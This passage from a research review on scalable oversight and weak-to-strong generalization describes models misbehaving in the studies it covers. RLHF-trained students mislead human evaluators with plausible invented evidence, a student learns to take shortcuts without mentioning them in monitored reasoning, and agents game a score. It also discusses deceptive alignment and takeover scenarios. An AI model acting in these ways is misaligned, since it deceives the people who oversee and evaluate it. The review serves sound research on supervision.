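This resembles a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images, say, and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. But here Hugh, the source of the real examples, cooperates. With the blocks, Eva would first recognise Hugh by his speed, so he would slow down and take ten seconds. He always completes the task and never knocks the pile over, so Arthur can no longer pass as Hugh by failing, but it can pass by stacking slowly. In the video game, Hugh would stop collecting stars.

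Playing every round with a person would be expensive, so Arthur would usually act alone once trained. Occasionally the system would pause before carrying out Arthur's action, and Hugh would choose an action without seeing Arthur's. Eva would then compare the two. Hugh needs to know how Eva tells his actions from Arthur's, so Eva's classifier has to be simple enough for him to understand, or Eva has to explain its guesses.

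Christiano's case for the method's safety is that nothing in it trains Arthur to bring about results in the world. Hugh makes all decisions about how to achieve the task. Hugh would be very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so if Eva can recognise a catastrophic action, it can infer that the action was probably Arthur's. Arthur then has a reason to avoid such actions.

This approach limits what Arthur can learn to what Christiano calls the intersection of Hugh and Arthur. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, the intersection can do neither, so it cannot move at all. A task is out of reach if Eva can learn to divide all the ways of doing it into two groups, one that Hugh cannot use and one that Arthur cannot use. This is a severe restriction when the supervisor is weaker, because Arthur never learns a task that Hugh cannot do. Christiano would extend Hugh's abilities with AI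 assistance but is unsure how often that would work. The argument also assumes that Eva can distinguish success from failure. If it can't, Arthur is once again optimising against a judge that misses some failures.

### Optimising while staying close to a copy

The usual compromise is much simpler. Researchers first train a student by imitation, then optimise the supervisor's approval with a penalty for moving away from that starting point. If π₀ is the imitating student, r(y) the rating of output y and β the strength of the penalty, the student maximises

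$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

and the ideal result is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A very large β leaves the student as an imitator, and a very small one lets it search almost freely.

Suppose 1% of the imitator's answers are excellent, another 1% contain the hidden flaw, and the supervisor rates both kinds one point above everything else. With β = 1, each kind rises to 2.6% of the student's answers. With β = 0.2, each rises to 38%. Whatever the value of β, both kinds increase by the same factor because the supervisor gives them the same score. The penalty limits the damage from the supervisor's mistakes by limiting all change, including improvement. It also keeps any behaviour with zero probability under π₀ at zero, so a robot that had learned only to fail at a task would continue to fail.

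### Whether imitation is the safer choice

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that a student that imitates people well would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they had, so a student that took control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a human. They think agents that plan over the long term and learn to be as competent as possible do pose an extinction risk, and they want regulators to treat such agents differently from imitators.

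Cohen and Hutter spend most of their paper answering six arguments that imitators would be dangerous anyway. In several of these, part of the student pursues its own goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, argued in 2008 that very good prediction requires deciding what to think about, that such decisions serve a goal, and that most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity. Cohen and Hutter reply that the part making these decisions would need a model of what they affect. Until the student outputs its prediction, those decisions affect only the computation that produces it, so the simplest adequate model leaves out the outside world. In 2023, Yudkowsky argued that a student able to simulate human planning must itself be able to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning subroutine only outputs a plan, and that the argument gives no reason to expect the student to carry it out.

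Christiano has suggested that a predictor might give weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings are broadcasting its data, and would then reproduce any well-timed "mistakes" those beings inserted to gain influence over our world. Cohen and Hutter think it is simpler to suppose that the data come directly from a world like ours. In a scenario by Gwern Branwen, a student comes to believe that it is a character in a story about an AI takeover. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author could not write a takeover plan that works, so an imitation of that author could not either.

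Cohen and Hutter spend longest on deceptive alignment, a possibility Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019. In this scenario, the student has a goal of its own and imitates well during training only so that training leaves the goal intact. Cohen and Hutter object that the original examples concern reinforcement learning. They also argue that during training the goal-directed part would only approve the output of another part, which does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the goal-directed part. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

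David Krueger's argument is the most relevant to weaker supervisors. He argues that "do X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do X as a human would", so a student might learn the first from demonstrations of the second and then pursue X by extreme means. Cohen and Hutter reply that human work is easy to distinguish from optimal work, so a capable predictor would learn the difference. They are probably right, but a student that learns how its supervisor differs from an optimal agent will also learn the supervisor's mistakes. Weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student learning the task itself instead of the supervisor's way of doing it, which is close to what Krueger fears.

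The safety argument also assumes a human supervisor. The fact that no human has ever taken over the world is less reassuring if the student copies another model, or a person working with thousands of copies of the student. The argument further assumes that the imitation is accurate, which *Against mimicry* questions, although the failure it describes, a robot dropping its blocks, is far less serious than a catastrophe.

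### What happens when students optimise approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a student's mistakes harder to spot. They began with two students of about 7 billion parameters each, both trained by imitation. One answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of coding problems with an average of 34 tests each.

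They then optimised each student against a flawed reward. For the questions, they tried a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they had noticed evaluators wrote only about 2.4 simple tests each, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in APPS. Finally, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew which version of the student model had produced the work.

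| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate (%) | Wrong outputs approved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Correctness barely changed after RLHF. With the task-specific reward, people judging the answers were less accurate than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the optimised code and wrote slightly more tests for it.

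The imitating students had also made many mistakes, but clumsier ones. Before RLHF, the student that answered questions sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other. It also invented evidence that was irrelevant or made no sense. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and the evidence it invented was plausible. The programs written after RLHF were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators resorted to running tests. In one case, the program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier student's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

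Wen and colleagues also trained students on a reward for actual correctness. Correctness rose, and people's approval of wrong outputs increased much less than with the flawed rewards. This suggests that most of the harm came from errors in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The study is a less clean comparison of imitation with optimisation, because the coding student had imitated correct reference programs, whereas its reward came from two easy tests. It does show that checking a student's outputs by hand may not reveal the problem. A probe, a small classifier applied to a network's internal activity, did little better than guessing, although the same technique had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

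A student can also learn to hide things from an automated grader. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts also covered the student's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the student took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions stayed roughly constant, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026). The penalty applied only to what it detected, and the easiest way to avoid it was evidently to stop mentioning the shortcuts.

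### Unreliable demonstrations and unreliable preferences

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) comes closer to using one supervisor in both ways. A small language model, fine-tuned on correct examples, wrote demonstrations for a larger student. A second version of the small model chose between pairs of answers. The tasks were solving school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, writing database queries, and following instructions safely.

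After imitating the small model's demonstrations, the larger student did better than the small model on every task, though it stayed well below the ceiling. Ye and colleagues then tried to improve the student with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts it to favour preferred answers without training a separate reward model. DPO has the same β as the KL penalty above. When comparisons came from a source that always picked the better answer, a small β worked best, since the student had a lot to unlearn. When they came from the small model, a small β led to over-optimisation, and only a fairly large one gave any improvement. But a large β also kept the student close to the errors it had learned by imitation.

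Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to correct the demonstrations:

1. Split the demonstrations in half and train a copy of the student on each half.
2. Have each copy answer the questions in the other half, because on its own half it would tend to repeat mistakes from its training examples.
3. Ask the supervisor to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
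4. Replace demonstrations where the supervisor prefers the new answer, starting with its most confident choices and changing at most 15% of the dataset.
5. Train the base model again from scratch on the revised dataset, then repeat.

With a 2-billion-parameter supervisor and a 7-billion-parameter student, accuracy on the maths problems after each round was as follows:

| Accuracy (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
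|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| Label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Replacing demonstrations without asking the supervisor made the student worse on all three tasks, so even poor comparisons were useful. They probably did less harm here partly because each round compares only one new answer with the old one, so after four rounds the supervisor has chosen among at most five answers to any question. In the example at the start of this section, choosing among five answers would raise the share of flawed answers from 1% to about 5%. Label refinement would still do badly if the supervisor reliably preferred wrong answers on some kind of question, because it would add those answers to the training data.

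A study with people gave similar results. Online workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations, with one to two minutes for each, and had up to a minute for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain a random forest (a machine learning method), described an unmapped forest in nature, and label refinement replaced this with the student's correct explanation. Over two rounds, refinement improved a 70-billion-parameter student more than DPO did. The results resembled those of the earlier experiments with reliable comparisons, which suggests that the workers found judging easy even in a hurry. The study is therefore little evidence about tasks that people cannot judge. Ye and colleagues optimised approval only with DPO, and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model may behave differently.

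### Stopping to collect fresh feedback

Over-optimisation is less of a problem if someone notices it and corrects the reward. Ye and Benton's method does this for tasks where an expert can judge the work but has time for only a little of it. The student trains against a proxy for the expert, a reward model built from the student's own base model. When the expert's ratings of new outputs start to fall, training stops, the expert writes detailed feedback on the student's current outputs, and the proxy learns from this feedback before training resumes. Checking early matters because Ye and Benton found over-optimisation difficult to reverse.

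Ye and Benton tried this on short stories by Qwen3-8B and plans for alignment experiments by Claude Haiku 4.5, with stronger Claude models as the expert. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for plans, and took around 100,000 expert judgements. Ye and Benton measured other methods by the share of that gain each one recovered, so the baseline for their PGR is the untrained student's score instead of the supervisor's.

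Training against the proxy without any expert feedback recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans, even when the researchers kept the best version from before the expert's scores fell. Putting the expert's guidance into the proxy's prompt raised the figure for stories to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert judgements than direct training, but did not improve the result for plans. Fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's feedback recovered about 80% of the gain for stories with up to 20 times fewer judgements than direct training, and all of it with three times fewer. For plans, it recovered all of the gain with 10 times fewer. In these runs, the researchers updated the proxy at fixed intervals instead of waiting for signs of over-optimisation.

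The written comments were essential. A proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores, with as much data as the best fine-tuned version, led to over-optimisation within 200 steps after every update. With equal amounts of data, a proxy trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. Unlike a score, which shows only that a story is bad, a comment can identify a fault that will recur in other stories the proxy evaluates.

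The experiments covered only two tasks, with one or two runs per method. The expert was a stronger model than the student, so the results apply to supervisors who lack time rather than skill. Fresh feedback can correct the proxy where it disagrees with the expert, but not the expert's own mistakes. Even training directly on the expert's scores eventually made the student's outputs nearly all alike, and Ye and Benton had to decide by hand when to stop training.

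## Weak-to-strong generalization: training on a weaker model's labels

In Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt's experiments, the larger student outperformed the small model it imitated even before label refinement began. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI had found in 2023 that this happens on a wide range of tasks, and later researchers have mostly copied their setup. Burns's team used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

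### The original experiment

Each experiment consists of the three training runs needed to calculate PGR, one each for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling. The researchers split the training data in half, keeping examples that share a question in the same half. The supervisor trains on the correct labels for one half, then labels the other half for the student. Because it never trained on the second half, it cannot repeat correct answers it has memorised.

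Burns and colleagues tried this on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, converted to yes-or-no questions. For example, a multiple-choice question became several question-answer pairs, and the model judged whether each answer was right. Half of the pairs had a right answer, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The supervisor provided soft labels.

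For chess puzzles, the model had to find the best move. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and then gave its most likely move for each of another 50,000. The last task was reward modelling, using OpenAI's own data for ChatGPT.

| Task | PGR with plain training | Effect of a larger student | Most helpful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
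| Chess | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps | PGR falls | Bootstrapping |
| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stays low | Extra training on the text of the responses |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but a student can do this even when fine-tuning has made it worse. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Their PGR could still be positive, because PGR compares the student with its supervisor, not with the model before fine-tuning.

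The reward modelling result matters most for current practice, since RLHF depends on a reward model. Burns and colleagues conclude that plain RLHF will probably work poorly for superhuman models. They measured only how accurately the reward models predicted preferences. They did not train another model to score highly on those reward models, so they did not test how the remaining errors would affect such training.

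### Distillation in reverse

Training a student on the supervisor's soft labels is almost exactly the distillation method Hinton, Vinyals and Dean used in 2015. The student minimises the same cross-entropy, but it is now the larger model. In ordinary distillation, any remaining difference between the two models is usually a defect, whereas here the student is useful only if it differs from its supervisor where the supervisor is wrong.

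A student that perfectly matched its supervisor's answers on new questions would make all the same mistakes and have a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues expect this outcome from standard training on unlimited data. The method therefore depends on the student not fully learning to match its supervisor, because the data is limited, training makes few passes over it, and pretraining has made some answers easier to learn than others.

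The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment with open models, describes this in Bayesian terms. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 examples and gets 200 wrong. A rule that reproduces the supervisor's labels fits all 1,000, while the correct rule fits only 800, so the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule. But the student may start with a much higher prior for the correct rule, because pretraining has taught it something similar, whereas the supervisor's rule includes many odd exceptions. With enough labels, the evidence for the supervisor's rule should outweigh the prior, if the student can represent that rule.

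Some evidence suggests that weak labels bring out knowledge the student already has. Burns and colleagues trained a linear classifier on correct labels to predict the answer from the student's final-layer activations. On a subset of the language tasks, the classifier was 72% accurate when the student had no fine-tuning and 78% accurate when the student had first been fine-tuned on weak labels. Fine-tuning the whole student on correct labels gave 82%. Training on flawed labels had evidently made the correct answers easier to read from the student's activations, even where its outputs were wrong.

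### The auxiliary confidence loss

If copying the supervisor too closely is the danger, one remedy is to give the student's own opinion some weight. Let w be the supervisor's probability that the answer to a question is yes, and s the student's. Burns and colleagues train the student to minimise

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(w, s) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\hat{s}, s)$$

where CE(a, b) is the cross-entropy of the prediction b against the target a, and

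$$\hat{s} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The term containing w is plain distillation. The term containing ŝ turns the student's current prediction into a firm yes or no and trains the student towards it, even when the supervisor's label differs. The weight α, which sets the balance between the two terms, rises steadily from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. This gives the student time to learn the task before the loss reinforces its predictions. The threshold t changes with each batch so that exactly half the examples count as yes, which matches the balance of the datasets and makes the student less likely to give the same answer to every example.

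The loss is equivalent to training on a single blended label:

$$L = \text{CE}\big((1-\alpha)w + \alpha\hat{s},\; s\big)$$

Suppose the supervisor gives yes a probability of 0.7, while the student gives it 0.2, which is below the threshold and so counts as 0. The blended label is 0.35 with α = 0.5 and 0.175 with α = 0.75, so in both cases the student can continue to answer no. Once α reaches 0.5, no label from the supervisor can move the target past one half when the student disagrees. The supervisor probably has most of its influence early in training, while α is small. This makes the loss risky, because it can also keep the supervisor from correcting the student's confident mistakes.

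With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. It also didn't help much on datasets where the gap between supervisor and student was small, or where larger models did worse even with correct labels. The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where researchers had long rewarded models for confident predictions on unlabelled examples.

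### Bootstrapping and other changes

In bootstrapping, the smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next, and so on up to the final student. This replaces one large step in model size with several smaller ones.

Suppose the first supervisor scores 40% and the next three models have ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%. If each step has a PGR of 0.5, the three students score 45%, 52.5% and about 61%. Training the largest model directly on the first supervisor's labels would give 55% with a PGR of 0.5, but only 43% with a PGR of 0.1. The calculation assumes that each new student corrects the errors it receives as easily as the last one did. This may be too optimistic, because the errors that remain after a round of training could be the easiest to copy.

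Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping on chess, using two intermediate models and a new set of 50,000 puzzles at each step. Plain training had worked only when the gap between supervisor and student was small. Bootstrapping raised performance gap recovered (PGR) substantially, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

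For reward modelling, they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations and all the responses, good and bad, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model got the same extra training. Some of the responses may have come from people or stronger models, so the student might have learned information that a weak supervisor could not have supplied.

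Many other ideas failed, including stronger regularisation and training the student to give the same answer when a question was rephrased. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels in which the supervisor was most confident helped when about 60% of the labels were correct, but not when 70% to 80% were correct.

### How the experiment differs from supervising superhuman models

Burns and colleagues describe two important differences between their experiment and the problem they care about. Both probably make the results look too good.

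The first concerns how easy the supervisor is to imitate. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, because so much of their training data comes from people. They might therefore easily learn to reproduce a human supervisor's answers, including the mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting a small language model's mistakes, so they may have given correct answers partly because the supervisor's wrong answers were harder to learn.

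The other difference is that pretraining had probably shown the students how to do many of the tasks. Questions like those in a school science dataset are common online, with answers by people who know the subject. On many tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly answered examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them, which suggests that the knowledge was easy to elicit. A superhuman model's most important abilities may never appear in any text, and they could be harder to elicit.

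Burns and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on such exposure by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise models that had learned from images without labels. These students also did much better than their supervisor. This is evidence against the idea that students only repeat answers they have seen, although recognising objects in photographs is not a superhuman skill. Burns and colleagues also suggest a more realistic test, in which people with a third-grade education supervise today's strongest models.

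### A replication with open models

EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B to supervise Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, including the 22 from the original study. The supervisor, the student and the ceiling were all nearly perfect on four of them, so there was no gap to recover. The student outperformed its supervisor on the other 21. The basic effect therefore does not depend on OpenAI's models or private data.

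Attempts to improve the basic method were much less reliable. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average benefit could be due to chance (p = 0.135). EleutherAI estimates that the confidence loss also made little difference in Burns and colleagues' experiments at comparable model sizes, so the two results are consistent. Having the student relabel its own training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels brought no consistent gain over two rounds. Neither did discarding the 10% of labels that disagreed most with the student's internal representations.

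EleutherAI favours the explanation that plain training already elicits nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. The effect of each method varied so much between datasets that nobody could have predicted which would work. Choosing a method, or checking that a student has generalised as intended, still requires some labels that are more reliable than the supervisor's.

### Learning which labels to trust

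Several later methods use reliable labels from one task to decide which weak labels to trust on another. In the method proposed by Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the student ignores its supervisor on questions it can probably answer by itself:

1. Give the student questions with known answers from ARC, a set of science questions, and train it to predict whether its own answer will be correct.
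2. Apply this prediction to the new task. Where the student's predicted chance of being correct is above 80%, use its own answer as the label.
3. Elsewhere, use the supervisor's label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of questions that the student represents in a similar way.
4. Train the student on the combined labels.

The adjustment in step 3 gives the original label a weight of 0.9 and the neighbours a total weight of 0.1, so it can reverse only labels that were already close to 50%. With a supervisor of 1.8 billion parameters and a student of 14 billion, the PGR on three datasets was as follows:

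| Method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Plain training, plus step 1 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Full selective method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

The third row comes from a control in which the student learned to predict its own success on ARC but still trained on all the supervisor's labels. Its improvement over plain training was about three quarters of the full method's on SciQ, two thirds on BoolQ and just over a third on CosmosQA. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the extra training on ARC, which uses correct labels, rather than from selecting which weak labels to use.

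The selective method also depends on whether the student's judgement of what it knows carries over to new tasks. Lang and colleagues measured how well that judgement separates questions the student gets right from those it gets wrong, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. After training on ARC, it scored 89 on SciQ, another set of science questions, but only 48 on the maths problems in GSM8K.

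In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train the student only on the supervisor's labels that they estimate are most likely to be right. A small network, called a trust function, makes this estimate using the activity in the supervisor's last layer when it answers a question. The network learns to do this from a dataset with known answers, then scores the supervisor's labels on new data. A trust function trained on MMLU exam questions could select labels for other multiple-choice datasets. It worked much less well when the format of the task changed, as from multiple-choice questions to chess.

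On multiple-choice questions, a Qwen3 student with 14 billion parameters scored 87.1% after training on the most trusted weak labels, 86.0% with randomly chosen weak labels and 87.0% with the same number of correct labels. But it had already scored 79.4% before any training, while its supervisor, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 52.6%. The untrained student would therefore have a PGR of 0.78 on the usual definition, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student's score. By this measure, random weak labels gave 87% of the improvement that correct labels gave, and trusted labels gave 101%.

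Chess shows more clearly what filtering contributes. The supervisor, again the 0.6-billion-parameter model, found the right move in only 6.9% of test puzzles. The 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy depended on its training data:

| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Supervisor's labels, random puzzles | 38.1 |
| Labels the supervisor was most confident in | 37.5 |
| Labels the trust function scored highest | 44.1 |
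| Correct labels for those same puzzles | 43.6 |
| Correct labels, random puzzles | 39.9 |

The supervisor's own confidence did not help, much as in the original study, so its internal activity must contain information about correctness that its stated probabilities lack. The student trained on trusted labels also beat the one trained on correct labels, but the two trained on different puzzles. Most of the advantage came from which puzzles the trust function selected, since correct labels for the trusted puzzles gave nearly the same result as the supervisor's labels, about 95% of which were right. The trusted puzzles were easier on average, but difficulty does not explain the advantage, because a random set of equally easy puzzles gave only 35.9%.

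Uzunoğlu and colleagues then built a chain in which each student supervised the next larger model. With trust filtering at every step, the final student reached 48.2%, better than learning directly from the smallest model or from an 8-billion-parameter one (46.1%). Without filtering, the chain reached only 39.1%, barely above the 38.1% from a single step. Bootstrapping may work well only if bad labels are removed before they reach the next student.

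The results were weaker for another model family, OLMo2. In chess, a 13-billion-parameter student reached 41.5% when trained on trusted labels, compared with 54.5% when trained on correct labels. The chess experiments were also an easy case, since the trust function was trained on correctly labelled puzzles from the same collection. Human supervisors have no last layer to read, so applying the idea to them would require some other evidence of when they are likely to be right.

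### Combining several supervisors

Supervisors that make different mistakes can partly correct each other. Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, adapt AdaBoost, an older method that trains a series of weak classifiers, each concentrating on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. Their version works on individual tokens. After training one small model, they give more weight to the tokens it predicted wrongly, draw a new training sample using those weights, and train another small model on it, for up to five rounds. When the group labels new questions, each model's probabilities for the next token get the weight

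$$\alpha_t = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon_t}{\varepsilon_t} - \log\frac{1-\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}}{\varepsilon_{\text{pre}}}$$

where ε_t is the model's weighted error rate and ε_pre is the error rate of the pretrained model before this training. If the pretrained model is wrong on 60% of tokens, a new model that is wrong on 40% gets a weight of 0.81, and one that is wrong on 50% gets half as much. A model no better than the pretrained one gets no weight.

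On ARC, a single supervisor of 3 billion parameters scored 54.0% and a group of them scored 57.0%. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 56.7% with the single supervisor and 58.7% with the group, close to the ceiling of 59.4%. In these experiments the student also trained on the supervisors' correctly labelled data. Training on that data alone gave 56.0%, so the single supervisor's labels added less than one point. On a set of maths questions, the single supervisor's labels added nothing, while the group's added 2.1 points.

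All the supervisors in such a group start from the same pretrained model, so they may share errors that no vote can remove. Choosing the most accurate supervisors can also be a mistake. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study students that learn by linear methods and show that a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student can learn. In one of their examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. Even unlimited unlabelled data may not show which set is better, though a few correct labels can.

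Weak models can be useful for the difference between them, as in Feng, Gao and colleagues' method of rewarding a student for changes that reinforcement learning made in a smaller model. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, use a difference to construct a new target for distillation:

$$z_{\text{target}} = z_{\text{student, before training}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{better}} - z_{\text{worse}})$$

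Each z is a model's set of raw scores for the next token, and the difference is between the scores of two models that are both smaller than the student. One pair was a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on maths. The trained version averaged 48.8% on four sets of competition problems. An 8-billion-parameter student that copied it directly reached 46.5%, while a student trained on the combined target reached 51.8%.

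Another pair, ordinary models with 4 billion and 0.6 billion parameters, needed no extra training. Yu and colleagues took the difference between the two models' output scores, added it to the student's own, and trained the student on the result. This raised the student from 17.0% to 23.0%, although the two models themselves reached only 14.9% and 1.7%. Training the student to copy either small model would presumably have made it worse.

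### Giving the research to AI agents

Researchers now also use AI to search for better methods. In Anthropic's 2026 study, which used this same experimental setup, copies of Claude raised PGR from the human researchers' 0.23 to 0.97. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the study in full. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The models had to predict which of two chatbot responses people preferred, and the test included questions from datasets that neither model had trained on.

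The four known methods that the human researchers had adjusted were:

- training on all the weak labels
- training only on the confident ones
- eliciting answers from the student without labels
- training the student to write critiques that help its supervisor

Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, for 800 hours in total. Each agent could write code and train models in its own workspace and read the others' findings on a shared forum. A separate server held the correct labels and returned a PGR for each set of predictions an agent submitted. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. According to Anthropic, agents without these suggestions soon converged on similar ideas and reached a PGR of only about three times the human result.

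One of their methods, which reached a PGR of 0.78, treats the correct label as unknown and estimates its probability from two imperfect sources, the supervisor and the untrained student:

1. Ask the untrained student which response is better, using several differently worded prompts and presenting the responses in both orders. Record how strongly it prefers one response each time.
2. For each pair of responses, note how confident the supervisor is, how strong the student's average preference is, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
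3. Fit a model of the supervisor's errors. It estimates, from the information in step 2, how likely the supervisor is to choose each response if response A is really better, and if B is. The correct labels are unknown, so the fitting procedure looks for the error rates that make the supervisor's actual labels most probable.
4. Combine the two sources with Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid \text{weak label}) \propto P(\text{weak label} \mid y)\,P(y)$$

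   where y is the correct label and P(y) comes from the student's preferences in step 1.
5. Soften the resulting probabilities where they are uncertain, and fine-tune the student on them.
6. Use the fine-tuned student's predictions to refit the error model and recalculate the labels. Do this twice.

Suppose the untrained student gives A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. The probability of A falls to 73% if the error model estimates that the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such pairs, and to 31% if it estimates 90%. This method gives the student's prediction more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable, whereas the confidence loss gives it the same weight on every question. But the method has no correct labels to check either model against. If the student and supervisor make the same mistake, their agreement raises the calculated probability of the wrong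 answer.

One of the agents' simpler methods trained the student on the more confident half of the supervisor's labels, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and reached 0.68. Another reached 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples whose labels best fitted the student's internal representations, although EleutherAI had found little benefit in similar filtering. The difference may be due to the models or the data, but the agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so their search used the test set and some of the improvement may be specific to it.

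Anthropic disqualified entries in which it caught agents gaming the score. In a follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), agents send their trained models to a separate evaluator that keeps the held-out data isolated.

Results on new tasks are therefore more informative than the 0.97. Wen and colleagues applied two of the best methods to judging solutions to maths and coding problems, changing only numerical settings such as the learning rate. Anthropic reports that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, about twice the human researchers' best result on code. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the answers the student gave before training, which were much less accurate for code than for maths.

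Wen and colleagues also tried the posterior-label method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and data on which responses people find helpful. The best version improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The posterior-label method had earlier reached 0.78, and the method that reached 0.97 did not get a production trial, although Anthropic describes this in its summary as a trial of the agents' most effective method. The untrained model's preferences between responses were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they elicited those preferences badly, because they had the model choose A or B in a single token, without reasoning first.

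## Why a student can outperform its supervisor

To explain weak-to-strong generalization, researchers have to show what stops the student from copying its supervisor exactly, and why the student ends up more accurate instead of just making different mistakes. They have several answers, but have proved them mostly for models far simpler than a language model.

### The misfit bound

Suppose a student cannot tell two wordings of a question apart, so it has to give both the same score. The correct score is 1 for each, and the supervisor gives 0.9 and 0.3. The student that best fits the supervisor's scores gives 0.6 to both. The supervisor's average squared error is 0.25 and the student's is 0.16. The improvement, 0.09, equals the average squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's.

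Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version of this. Let d be the average squared difference between two functions' outputs, and let w be the supervisor, s the student and y the truth. Then

$$d(s, y) \le d(w, y) - d(s, w)$$

The last term is the misfit, the disagreement that remains after the student has fitted the supervisor's labels as closely as it can. If the supervisor's error is 0.25 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.15. The proof makes three assumptions:

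- The truth is one of the functions the student can learn.
- Those functions form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor.

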